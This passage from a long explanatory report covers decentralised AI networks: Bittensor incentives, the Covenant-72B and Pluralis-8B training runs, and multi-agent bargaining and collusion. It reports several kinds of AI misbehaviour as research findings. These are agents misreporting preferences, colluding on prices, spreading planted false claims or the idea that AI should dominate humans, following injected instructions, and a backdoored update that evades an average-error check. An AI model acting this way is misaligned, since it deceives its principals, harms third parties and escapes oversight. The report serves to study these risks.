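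New validators have a particular reason to copy. *Weight Copying*, a page from the Bittensor data service Taostats, explains that they need good returns to attract stake, but need a high stake to get good returns. Copying gives them respectable results immediately, but it also means fewer validators check the work themselves. If Y copied X in the example, the 75% majority would rest on X's opinion alone.

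Bittensor counters copying by keeping new scores secret for a while. Validators submit their scores encrypted, and the network reveals them later, so copiers have only old scores to work from. As Bittensor points out in its documentation, this works only if the scores change enough in the meantime. In a subnet where the same miners stay on top for weeks, last week's scores are nearly as useful to a copier as today's.

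In August 2025, TrustedStake, a company that invests customers' TAO with validators, claimed that its own system and Bittensor's changes had made the gap in returns between copiers and honest validators negligible (TAO Daily, *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*). Even if returns are now about equal, copying could still be more profitable, because copiers don't pay for testing.

### How much each subnet receives

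Yuma Consensus divides money within a subnet, while a separate rule sets each subnet's share of the new TAO. In total, the new TAO is worth about $1.2 million a day at March 2026 prices. Bittensor has changed the rule for sharing it among subnets repeatedly since Lui and Sun's data ended. Before then, the 64 validators with the most stake decided each subnet's share. FalconX's *State of Bittensor* notes that a far smaller group was effectively in control because votes were weighted by stake.

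On 13 February 2025, Bittensor began using a market to decide how to divide new TAO among its subnets. Each subnet now has its own token, which people buy with TAO from a pool containing both. The price is the amount of TAO in the pool divided by the amount of the subnet's token. A purchase raises the price because it adds TAO to the pool and removes subnet tokens, keeping the product of the two amounts constant. At first, the network divided new TAO among subnets in proportion to these prices.

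The same purchase moves the price much more in a small pool. If the pool contains T units of TAO and somebody spends t, the price rises by

(1 + t/T)² − 1

Spending 10 TAO on a subnet's token raises the token's price by 2% if its pool holds 1,000 TAO, but by 21% if the pool holds 100. Maymin, who co-owns a project on Bittensor, derived a version of this relationship and tested it on 13 months of prices. Tokens of the smallest third of subnets gained on average 1.01 percentage points a day more than those of the largest third. In December 2025, a scheduled change halved the supply of new TAO, which should also have halved this gap. The gap fell from 1.17 to 0.51 points.

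So part of the growth in small subnets' prices came from how the pools work, not from any improvement in their AI services. Investors could not correct this by trading, because even with $100,000 the costs would have exceeded the gains. Subnets that attracted more money also received more new TAO, which created a feedback loop.

In November 2025, Bittensor began basing each subnet's share of emissions on net purchases, averaged over time, instead of prices. By mid-2026 it had returned to a price-based formula, as TAO Daily's *TaoFlow Is Gone as Bittensor Ships Its Biggest Emission Mechanism Overhaul Yet* reports.

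Bittensor's *The V440 Upgrade* (2026) also acknowledges that even subnets nobody used had been collecting rewards. Since July 2026, subnets priced above a threshold near the price of the 32nd-ranked subnet have received rewards in proportion to their price, while rewards for those below it shrink rapidly. Bittensor expects this to make starting a subnet cheaper, because people will no longer pay for a place just to collect rewards. But a new subnet will earn little until buyers push up its price, and they may do so because they expect the token to rise, even if nobody uses the service.

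Bittensor's *Releases* lists further changes. In July, Bittensor introduced collateral for miners who register, a form of the deposits that other networks use against false identities. Since October, each subnet owner has been able to choose how to divide the subnet's rewards. Owners can take up to 33%, compared with 18% before, validators can get at most 50%, and miners must get at least 33%. Bittensor has also announced an optional alternative to Yuma Consensus that would drop the median and let the validator with the most stake determine miners' pay.

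The redesign ended the largest validators' direct control over the subnets' shares, but stake still determines who gets paid within a subnet. Maymin's data run to March 2026 but cover prices, not individual holdings, so they cannot show whether stake has become less concentrated since Lui and Sun's study.

### Training one model among strangers

Some networks pay participants to train a model together. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. In a data centre, thousands of chips exchange corrections to these parameters at every step over very fast links. Strangers on the internet have much slower links, may disconnect at any moment, and may send useless corrections to collect a reward.

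*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters that the company Covenant AI trained with outside participants on a Bittensor subnet. (Covenant AI has since left Bittensor.) Each participant trained a full copy of the model on its own portion of the data and shared the changes. This relied on two pieces of software: SparseLoCo, which reduced the amount of data participants had to send, and Gauntlet, which checked what they sent.

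With SparseLoCo, each peer takes 30 training steps alone before it communicates. It then calculates d, the difference between the shared model and its own version. It adds e, the changes left over from earlier rounds, and sends only the biggest values:

sent = Q(Top(0.95e + d))

new e = 0.95e + d − sent

Top selects the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, ignoring their signs, and Q rounds each to one of four levels. The peer carries over whatever it didn't send, so a small change that keeps pointing in the same direction eventually gets sent. All peers then subtract the average of the selected updates from the shared model, which leaves them with identical copies.

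Uncompressed, 4,096 values take up 131,072 bits at 32 bits each. SparseLoCo sends only 64 of them, using 2 bits for each value's size and 12 bits for its position, for a total of 896 bits, about 146 times fewer. Peers spent 20 minutes computing in each round and an average of 70 seconds on everything else. For INTELLECT-1, an earlier model one seventh the size, peers needed 8.3 minutes to synchronise after about 38 minutes of computing.

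In Gauntlet, a validator tests a sample of the updates. It measures the model's error on a small batch of text, applies one peer's update and measures again. The more the error falls, the higher the peer's score, and a running ranking evens out lucky results. Each peer also gets its own data to train on, and an honest peer's update should reduce the error most on that data. A peer whose update helps more with random text gets a negative score, because it may have copied somebody else's work. Gauntlet also rescales the updates so that no single large one can dominate the average.

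Anyone with the same update and text can repeat this measurement, so it is much closer to Filecoin's proof of storage than to an opinion about a summary. But it is narrower than a full safety check. An update could improve the model's predictions on ordinary text while also making it misbehave when a rare phrase appears, and a test of average error would probably miss this.

On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates each round and the validator selected 16.9 of them, with a maximum of 20. At least 70 peers contributed over the run. Anyone could join without approval, but each peer needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which rules out almost all private individuals.

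### Pluralis-8B

In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a training method that let people use consumer graphics cards. Their company, Pluralis Research, trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens over 40 days in May and June 2026. Contributors supplied 330 of the machines, or nodes, and the company supplied the rest.

The Agora system divides the model into seven stages, and each node holds only one. A coordinating program sends a piece of text to a node with the first stage, passes its output to a node with the second, and so on. The last stage calculates the error, and the corrections return by the same route. Several nodes hold copies of each stage, so the program can give more work to fast nodes and skip those that have gone offline.

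Without compression, the output of one stage would be 671 megabits for each piece of text, which would take more than three seconds to send over the slowest connection Pluralis allowed. Pluralis therefore designed the model so that a node could send about 51 numbers per token instead of 5,120, and the next node could reconstruct the full output exactly. To keep copies of a stage from diverging, nodes averaged 5% of its parameters every 20 steps, so that every parameter was averaged once every 400 steps.

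A new contributor usually had an out-of-date copy of its stage. For 400 steps, it received the averages but no training text. It then processed text for another 100 steps before its work counted. Avraham and colleagues found no significant spikes in the model's error when newcomers finished this process, even though nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. Around step 40,000, many contributors left at once and the error rose, but it recovered within a few thousand steps.

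For each unit of available computing power, the run processed 63% as much text as a standard data-centre setup. The model's error stayed slightly above that of a centrally trained version. Avraham and colleagues ran the central version for 27,000 steps, less than half as long. Both versions had the same compressed design, so the comparison shows the effect of training over an unreliable network but not the effect of compression.

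The researchers also deliberately disrupted the training of a smaller, one-billion-parameter model. Progress slowed substantially when fewer than about 85% of the nodes completed the averaging rounds, and recovered once the failing nodes were gone. These tests involved slow and broken nodes, not hostile ones. Agora's main defence against sabotage is to check that each new node is running unmodified software, and it does not test each update as Gauntlet does.

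Pluralis's run had room for about 60 contributors at a time, and demand was far higher. Requests came from 612 internet addresses, of which 208 got in at least once. Almost all refusals happened because the run was full. Successful applicants waited a median of 5.8 hours.

| | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training text | 1.1 trillion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
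| Outside participants | At least 70 peers | 330 nodes from 176 operators |
| Limit at any one time | 20 selected per round | About 60 contributors |
| Minimum equipment | Eight B200 chips | One graphics card with 24 GB of memory |
| What each participant held | The whole model | One of seven stages |
| Main check | Effect of each update on the model's error | Software, equipment and connection before joining |

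### How far behind central training they are

Covenant-72B performed roughly as well as older centrally trained models of similar size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, it scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and 65.5% for K2, a 65-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project. On HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6%, below LLaMA-2's 84.3% and K2's 82.9%. LLaMA-2, released in 2023, was trained on nearly twice as much text as Covenant-72B.

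Current leading models, such as GPT-6 Astra, are much more capable. They reason at length before they answer and carry out long tasks as agents. Covenant AI left examples of such reasoning out of the training data for its chat version, and that version can handle only 8,192 tokens at once. It solved 63.9% of a set of school-level maths problems, while K2's chat version solved 79.0%. Pluralis-8B is smaller still. Its makers wanted to show that the system could handle a realistic training run, not to build a leading model.

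The gap in computing power is also large. Twenty Covenant peers with eight chips each would have 160 in total, although some peers had more. Meta trained Llama 3 405B in 2024 on 16,384 chips of an older type. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Pluralis-8B took 3.1 × 10²², about a fifteenth as many.

Avraham and colleagues argue that their method should get easier to use with bigger models. Doubling a model's width quadruples the computing at each stage but only doubles the data sent, so slow connections matter less. They base this on a calculation, not a larger run. Big models may also need more stages, and each one adds a delay as text travels across the internet. Money is an obstacle too, since somebody has to attract and coordinate a hundred times as many chips.

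### Who was in charge

By the definition Kryś and colleagues use, training is decentralised only if nobody coordinates it centrally, and neither run qualifies. Covenant AI's team chose the model's design, data and training schedule. It extended the schedule when fewer peers than expected took part, and changed how strongly each round's updates affected the model when progress stalled. Gauntlet's validator decided whose updates counted. Covenant AI then produced the chat version outside the network.

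Pluralis had even more control. It operated the service that admitted every node, assigned it to a stage and issued its credentials. The credentials expired quickly, so Pluralis could expel a node by refusing to renew them. Contributors could work only on the five middle stages, while Pluralis ran the first and last, which had about 30% of the run's computing power. It also kept four nodes in each middle stage, and only its own nodes calculated the averages. Avraham and colleagues write that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

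Pluralis hopes that future models will belong collectively to the people who train them, because no participant will have enough of the model to use it alone. In this run, no contributor had enough to do so, but Pluralis could assemble the complete model because it had nodes in all seven stages and regularly saved their contents.

Contributors to Pluralis-8B could leave if they disliked how the company ran the project, but they could not take the model with them. Each Covenant peer had a full copy, and Covenant AI published the finished model and earlier versions under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. A group that disagreed with Covenant AI could therefore continue training without its permission, if it could find enough chips and agree on who would choose the data.

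## How agents with different values reach decisions

A group that wanted to continue training Covenant-72B without Covenant AI would have to decide which data to use. If some members wanted to include medical records and others did not, they would need a procedure for choosing, and the procedure can determine which side wins.

### Why agents disagree

Two agents may disagree because their principals want different things, because training gave their models different dispositions, or because one agent has misunderstood its principal. The remedy depends on the cause. If the principals disagree, they need a vote or a bargain, but an agent that has misread its instructions only needs to ask its principal to clarify them.

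Suppose a hospital's agent opposes sharing patient records and a drug company's agent supports it. A researcher can test whether the disagreement comes from the models or their instructions by swapping the two models and keeping each side's instructions the same. If the hospital's agent still opposes sharing, the instructions are probably responsible, but if the two agents trade positions, the models probably are. To find out whether the instructions match what the hospital's managers want, the researcher has to ask the managers whether they would share the records before they see the agent's answer.

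*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, cites work by Imas and colleagues, which found that results still varied substantially between principals after agents took over the negotiating. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), five models play a game in which a group of six must share a risk. Some get neutral instructions, while others are told that only their own cash payoff matters, which helps to separate a model's habits from the effects of its instructions.

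In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees each brought in a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for them. To test how well the agents understood their principals, Anthropic also had the employees rank ten books themselves. The agents' rankings agreed with their principals' on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

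An agent may also know what its principal wants but fail to defend it. As *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) points out, most agents deal with only one person, the user they serve. An agent that phones a company to dispute a bill has to protect its user's interests against the person it is talking to, and developers rarely train or test agents for this.

### How models behave by default

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets three points if both cooperate and one if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets five and the other gets nothing. Defecting always scores more in a single round, but two players who keep defecting get only a third of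 the points they would get by cooperating.

The models performed similarly in auctions and in games that require players to make matching choices. But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its size or reasoning ability. Anthropic's four larger models all had rates between 69% and 72%, while Google's ranged from 8% to 57%.

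Models with similar averages could behave differently at the end of a game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth of ten rounds, then defected every time in the last, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. A network that judged agents by their early conduct could miss this difference.

Upgrading a model can also change how an agent behaves even when its principal's wishes stay the same. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time, but the later GPT-5 Mini cooperated only 6.3%.

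The range of averages is imprecise because the models did not all face the same opponents. Sixteen mostly cheap models played both each other and fixed strategies, while the nine more advanced ones played only fixed strategies, once in each condition. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent cooperated but only 4.5% of the time after a defection, so its average depends heavily on which opponents it faced. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated with any opponent, so the two models do differ, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

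When models play against each other, one agent's disposition can change another's behaviour. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on four models that played each other in every combination. The larger models always cooperated among themselves. When one of them played the smallest, an eight-billion-parameter model that usually defected, both ended up defecting. The effect was weaker when the models reasoned in writing before choosing.

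These are default habits, and a principal's instructions may override them. Tang and Yeh's *CoopValue* uses 1,778 scenarios that set one value against another to test how 24 models' priorities vary with the kind of cooperation. But *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, by Tang, Pan and colleagues, found that models' rankings of values change with the prompt. A network that screened agents with one set of questions could therefore misjudge how they would behave in a real negotiation.

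### One data rule, three agents

Suppose agent A acts for a hospital, B for a university laboratory and C for a drug company. They need a rule for a shared research database. Under a strict rule, records never leave the hospital. A medium rule lets the three members use anonymised copies, and an open rule lets anyone download them. The agents value the rules as follows, and no agreement is worth 0 to each:

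| | Strict | Medium | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Value to B | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Value to C | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| First choices | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total value | 10 | 17 | 20 |
| Product of the values | 0 | 180 | 0 |

In a majority vote, B and C choose the open rule and A gets nothing. The vote uses only each agent's ranking, so nobody has to compare the hospital's interest in privacy with the company's interest in data. But it also ignores how much each agent cares, so the result would be the same even if the strict rule were worth 1,000 to A.

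Choosing the highest total also produces the open rule, with 20 points. This procedure accounts for how strongly agents feel, but it assumes that a point means the same for every agent. Doubling A's numbers would make the medium rule win with 23 points, and tripling them would make the strict rule win with 30, one more than the medium rule. The group can't determine which scale is correct because there is no natural unit.

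The mathematician John Nash proposed a bargaining solution that avoids this problem. It multiplies the agents' gains over having no agreement and picks the option with the highest product. The medium rule scores 6 × 6 × 5 = 180, while the other two score zero because each leaves at least one agent with no gain. Doubling A's numbers would double every product and leave the order unchanged, so the agents don't need a common scale. Nash's theory also allows them to agree on a lottery between rules. The highest-scoring lottery gives the medium rule a 74% chance and the open rule 26%, for a product of about 197.

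The Nash solution depends instead on what happens if the talks fail. Suppose the laboratory could get similar data elsewhere, worth 7 to it. The medium rule is worth only 6 to B, so B would do better to walk away. Only the open rule would leave every agent at least as well off as it would be without an agreement. A party with a good alternative therefore has more bargaining power, even if its claim to the data is weak.

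The agents can reach another bargain if they can pay each other. If the values are in thousands of dollars, moving from the medium rule to the open one gives B $4,000 more and C $5,000 more but costs A $6,000. B and C together gain $9,000, which is enough to compensate A. For example, if B pays A $3,000 and C pays A $4,000, all three end up $1,000 better off than under the medium rule.

This treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone, although a rich company can outbid a poor one for something it wants only slightly. It also assumes that money can make up for the loss, but the hospital's patients may not feel compensated by a payment to the hospital. B and C will pay only if A can block the open rule, because under majority voting they get it for free.

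### Why agents may misreport what they want

All these results assume that the agents report their values honestly. But if agents score each rule from 0 to 10 and the group chooses the one with the highest total, A can do better by exaggerating. If A claims that the medium rule is worth 10 to it instead of 6, that rule's total rises to 21 and it beats the open rule. B can respond by claiming that the medium rule is worth nothing to it, which makes the open rule win again but leaves totals that no longer reflect the agents' real values.

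Bargaining also rewards false claims. B could get the open rule by falsely claiming to have the alternative source of data. If payments are possible, A has a reason to overstate its loss. But if A demands $10,000, the deal fails, because B and C gain only $9,000 from it.

Ranked voting can also reward agents for misrepresenting their preferences. Suppose two agents support the strict rule, two support the open rule, and a fifth prefers the medium rule but would take open over strict. If the rule with the most first-choice votes wins, the fifth agent has reason to vote for the open rule, because an honest vote would leave the strict and open rules tied.

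In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that every voting rule that chooses one winner without using chance either lets one voter decide everything or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting its preferences. This holds when at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order. The theorem doesn't show that voters always gain by lying, or that they know enough about the other voters to do it successfully.

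The theorem does not rule out honest voting in every case. With only two options, nobody has a reason to lie in a majority vote. Honest voting can also work when the options can be placed along a line and each agent likes an option less the further it is from that agent's favourite. The group then picks the middle favourite. In this example the favourites are strict, open and open, so the middle one is open, and A cannot change that by misreporting.

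Economists have also designed payments that make it best for each agent to report its values honestly. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, the group chooses the option with the highest total reported value, and each agent pays for the loss its participation causes the others. Without B, the medium rule would win and give A and C a combined value of 11. With B, the open rule wins and they get 10, so B pays 1. By the same method, C pays 2 and A pays nothing.

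The money cannot go to A, because A would then gain by misreporting its values to increase the payments. The hospital therefore gets no compensation. The mechanism also fails if B and C collude. If both claim that the open rule is worth 20 to them, the rule would still win if either one were removed, so neither pays. An owner who secretly controlled both agents could do this easily, which is another reason for a network to check whom each agent represents.

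These results assume rational players, but an agent that runs on a language model may not behave rationally. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a way to measure the difference. Researchers give each agent private values, use its messages to work out what values it claims to have, and count how often a false claim changes the outcome in its favour. This measure would count honest mistakes as well as lies, but both leave the other side worse off.

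A confidential mediator may help when agents are afraid to reveal a compromise they would accept. At a retreat run by the Cooperative AI Foundation, participants suggested that each side could privately tell an AI system its limits, which the system could erase if no deal was possible. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) describes a test of a similar idea with real parties, in which a neutral model talks briefly with both sides and proposes a new agreement that takes effect only if both accept. Secrecy makes honesty safer, but an agent can still get a better proposal by persuading the mediator that it has a good alternative.

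### Equal budgets and unequal agents

Agents that compete for divisible resources, such as computing time, don't all have to accept the same outcome. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency and letting their agents bid. Agents could also pay each other for concessions. If two users want the same holiday apartment, one agent can give way in return for credits and spend them on something its user cares about more.

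One approach builds on an auction devised by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A fair result has to pass his envy test, meaning no user would prefer another user's purchases and remaining credits to their own. Suppose two users start with 100 credits each. One buys computing time for 70, and the other buys access to a dataset for 40. The result passes if the first user prefers the computing time and 30 credits to the dataset and 60 credits, and the second prefers the opposite.

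Tomašev and colleagues would also accept a version in which the agents judge whether they envy one another. This is a weaker test, because an agent that has misunderstood its user may be content with things the user doesn't want. The network must also tell users apart, because otherwise anyone who poses as ten people would get ten budgets. People with no agent would have no say unless the network included them in another way.

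The auction works less well for a rule that binds everyone. If A, B and C each had 100 credits and spent them all on the data rule, B and C would together outbid A by 200 to 100, just as they would outvote it. Equal budgets would help A only if the group had several decisions to make and A could save its credits for the one it cared about most.

Tomašev and colleagues themselves also raise the objection that equal budgets don't guarantee equal bargaining power, because a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or make better use of what it buys. They cite an experiment from *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) in which nine models haggled with each other over real products.

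Zhu and colleagues compiled a list of 100 electronic devices, vehicles and properties with their retail prices, and used 50 of them in the test. They had GPT-4o estimate the wholesale costs, which only the seller knew. The buyer received one of five budgets, from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. The buyer was supposed to get the lowest price without exceeding the budget, and the seller was supposed to make the most profit without selling below cost. Each negotiation could last up to 30 rounds.

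The researchers then compared 39 cases in which every pair of agents had reached a deal. When both sides used DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, the buyer got an average of 6.1% off the retail price. The discount fell to 3.0% when only the buyer switched to GPT-3.5, and rose to 17.4% when only the seller did. Across three weak models, buyers using them paid roughly 2% more than when both sides used DeepSeek-R1, while sellers using them received 9.5% less.

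The 9.5% loss is a share of revenue, so the share of profit lost is larger. A seller who expects $100 for an item that cost $80 would lose almost half the profit. However, the average payment in these cases was about $1.4 million, so the percentages probably reflect property sales more than sales of phones or cars.

Some agents also exceeded their budgets, Qwen2.5-7B in 11.8% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 0.4%. Some buyers with a budget above the retail price told the seller how much they had and then paid more than the listed price. Buyers with larger budgets generally bargained less. All nine models are now old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current agents, but unequal skill remains a problem as long as some people use better models than others.

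Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a similar gap with newer models and real belongings. Agents for 69 employees bought and sold items in an office marketplace, with no human intervention once trading began. In the version whose deals were honoured, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran versions that randomly assigned each employee's agent either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

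The employees didn't notice the disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on sales or prices, once Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. A user with a weak agent may therefore not know they are at a disadvantage, and better instructions may not fix it.

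A network could give extra credits to people with weaker agents. It would then have to measure each agent's skill, and owners would have a reason to make their agents look weaker than they are. Giving everyone the same model would be simpler, but the network would then depend on that model's developer.

### Agents that write a constitution

In the data-rule example, the options are already given. *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines an earlier step, in which agents with different values propose the rules. The study used communities of 4, 10 or 30 agents, all running on Llama 3.1 70B.

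The researchers gave agents their values through stories instead of labels. They generated 84 ethical dilemmas, such as a choice between honesty and loyalty, and a person matched each one to values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten, which includes security, power, tradition and benevolence. For each dilemma, a model wrote a story that expressed the chosen value, and a second model removed implausible stories. Each agent then reflected on its story and described what it valued. Some agents had one value and others had two compatible ones. Some communities shared similar values, some had a balanced mix, and a control group had no assigned values.

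Huang and colleagues let agents talk freely in pairs for 25 rounds, then told them to create a constitution. Each agent proposed two rules on its own and could comment on the others' proposals, but the agents held no vote. A community of 30 therefore ended up with about 60 proposed rules and no procedure for choosing among them.

Assigning values to agents made the rules they proposed somewhat more varied. In the control group, nearly 90% of the rules were what Huang and colleagues call Rousseauian, meaning that they promoted inclusion and the common good. Among agents with assigned values, 80.3% of the rules were Rousseauian and 15.7% were Lockean, meaning that they concerned individual rights and fair procedures. Agents that valued power or security were more likely to propose Hobbesian rules, which emphasise hierarchy and order.

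Agents without assigned values mostly made polite small talk, while those with values discussed topics such as voting systems and accountability. Balanced communities scored highest on the researchers' measures of discussion and rule-making, followed by communities with similar values and then the control group. When each agent had two values, communities proposed 20% to 30% more rules that the researchers rated as high quality. Larger communities also did better, although growing from 10 agents to 30 helped less than growing from 4 to 10.

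Huang and colleagues warn in their abstract that extreme diversity causes instability, but none of their reported results show this. They also describe a plateau beyond about 30 agents, but they tested no larger groups. The study shows that assigned values can affect what agents discuss and propose, but it does not show whether agents with conflicting values can agree on one constitution or follow it.

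*Human Values Matter* (2026) examines how agents treat each other. When the researchers strengthened benevolence in every agent, the agents shared resources and formed reciprocal relationships. Some other values affected agents differently from how they affect humans, so designers can't assume that a value which helps a human community will help a community of agents.

### Whether agents' agreement reflects people's agreement

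Agents that share a model may agree more than the people they represent do. In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five agents to answer 223 questions from the World Values Survey as typical people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. They scored how far apart the answers were, from 0 for identical answers to 100 for opposite extremes on every question. The most common human answers in the five countries scored 44.1. The agents scored 25.1 when they all ran on GPT-5.4 and 36.1 when they all ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest score among 18 models.

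Giving the agents different models helped only a little. Xu and colleagues calculated the score for all 1.9 million combinations, and the best was 1.65 points above the best single model. When agents saw each other's answers before responding, their diversity fell by another 1.27 points on average. The human score may exaggerate the differences between countries, because it treats a narrow majority as if everyone agreed. It also hides disagreement within each country, which matters more for an agent that represents one person.

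These smaller differences could affect decisions. In another test, each agent chose four of 13 public projects. The group with the least diverse values concentrated its votes on a few projects, while the most diverse group spread them more widely. The two groups represented different countries, though, so diversity alone may not explain the difference in votes.

Even agents with independent errors can give a false impression of consensus. Suppose three agents choose between two options, and each picks the one its principal prefers 61% of the time, the figure from Project Swap. If two principals prefer one option and the third prefers the other, all three agents will still agree with probability

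0.61² × 0.39 + 0.39² × 0.61 ≈ 0.24

If the principals are unanimous, the agents will be unanimous with probability

0.61³ + 0.39³ ≈ 0.29

Agents are therefore almost as likely to be unanimous when their principals disagree as when their principals agree. An agent that knew its principal better would be more reliable, and people's strongest preferences are probably easier to learn than their views on two similar books. But agents clearly can't learn enough in five minutes of conversation for their consensus to be treated as the people's.

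The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) wants to test agents before they represent people in markets or politics. One proposed test is whether a person could tell their agent's decisions from their own. In its more limited early work, CIP gives a model a demographic profile, asks it to predict how that group answered a survey, and compares the prediction with answers from thousands of people in 70 countries. A model could do well on this test and still misrepresent an individual, since correctly predicting that 60% of a group supports a policy doesn't show which members support it.

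A network could instead ask each principal to approve the result, but approval is weak evidence if the agent has already recommended an answer. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with an AI agent. Anthropic randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If the hospital's managers approve the medium rule after their agent recommends it, they may be following the agent's judgement instead of checking it. It would be better to have principals decide a sample of questions before they see any recommendation, though this takes some of the time the agents were supposed to save.

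## Failures that arise from the network as a whole

Agents that represent their principals faithfully can still fail as a group. Suppose ten companies each run an agent that relies on the same data service, which answers up to 1,000 requests a day. Each company tests its agent alone and finds no problem, because one agent needs only 150 requests to finish a day's work. When all ten agents run, they need 1,500 requests a day, and the service stops answering before they finish.

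Language models often fail to allow for the limits of a shared resource. Reid and colleagues describe GovSim, a set of simulations in which groups of agents share a resource, such as a fishery, that renews itself if they don't take too much. With neutral instructions, the agents used up the resource quickly in most rounds.

Owners who know each other can test their agents together. This is much harder in an open network, because nobody knows which agents will join, and the mix may be different six months after the test.

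### How errors spread

Errors and malicious instructions can pass from agent to agent in ordinary messages. A simple model of epidemics shows how much the rate of spread matters. Start with one compromised agent, and suppose that each compromised agent affects R others in the next round. Round n then has Rⁿ new cases. If R is 1.5, the tenth round alone has

1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58

new cases, and the total by then is about 171. If safeguards halve R to 0.75, the outbreak shrinks, and the expected total over all rounds, including the first agent, is

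1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4

The model leaves out a lot. A real network has a limited number of agents, so an outbreak slows as it runs out of new agents to affect. Agents also differ in how many others they reach. Among a hundred agents, 99 might each pass a fault to 0.9 others on average, while one hub passes it to 60. The overall average is still about 1.5, but most faults would die out before reaching the hub, and any that reached it would affect most of the network at once.

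In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), an agent's chance of adopting an error rises with each neighbour that repeats it. If three neighbours each independently have a 20% chance of convincing the agent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

The same study tested teams built with six software frameworks by planting a false claim in one agent's instructions. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on the claim, even in some teams with designated reviewers. Ordinary mistakes may spread less easily, because an agent has more reason to doubt its own guess than a statement in its instructions.

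*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) offers a way to connect tests of single agents to the behaviour of the group. Its method measures how each agent responds to faulty input, then combines the results according to how the agents are connected. This compares how strongly errors spread in different systems, so it could help an engineer choose between designs. But the method requires testing every agent, which is unlikely to be possible in an open network.

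Agents can also pick up goals from each other. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents on a shared coding project and gave one of them an ideology to spread by private message. They counted another agent as infected if its own notes clearly advocated the ideology. A devotion to whales spread widely. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on three of the models tested, including Gemini 3 Flash, but agents running on GPT-5.4 and two Claude models resisted it.

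Few agents adopted either kind of idea when the first agent could reach the others only through an intermediary. A short warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all the spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, judge the risk real but limited for now.

A shared tool can spread an error among agents that have no contact with each other, because it gives them all the same faulty result. Filtering messages between agents does little to prevent this, whereas removing the tool protects all of them. Agents increasingly write such tools themselves, so one agent's mistake can end up in a tool that thousands of others use. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute in which the share of tools on MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

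Failures of this kind have already happened outside the laboratory. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that agents from several makers installed suspicious code inside corporate networks. The researchers behind the finding had found exploitable references in files on 120 web domains. Another group counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to slip instructions to agents that read posts on Moltbook. Neither case shows an infection passing down a long chain of organisations, the risk that the simple model describes.

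### Collusion without a conversation

Two pricing agents can keep prices high without communicating. Suppose two shops sell the same item, which costs them $10, to 100 customers a day. If both charge $15, each sells 50 and makes $250 a day. If one agent cuts its price to $14, its shop wins all 100 customers and makes $400 that day. The other agent matches the price the next day, and from then on each shop makes $200 a day, $50 less than before the cut.

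The price cut earns the shop an extra $150 once but costs it $50 every day afterwards, so by the fifth day the shop is worse off. An agent that learns this will leave the price at $15, and so will its rival. Economists call this tacit collusion. Neither owner asked for it, and there are no messages for an investigator to find.

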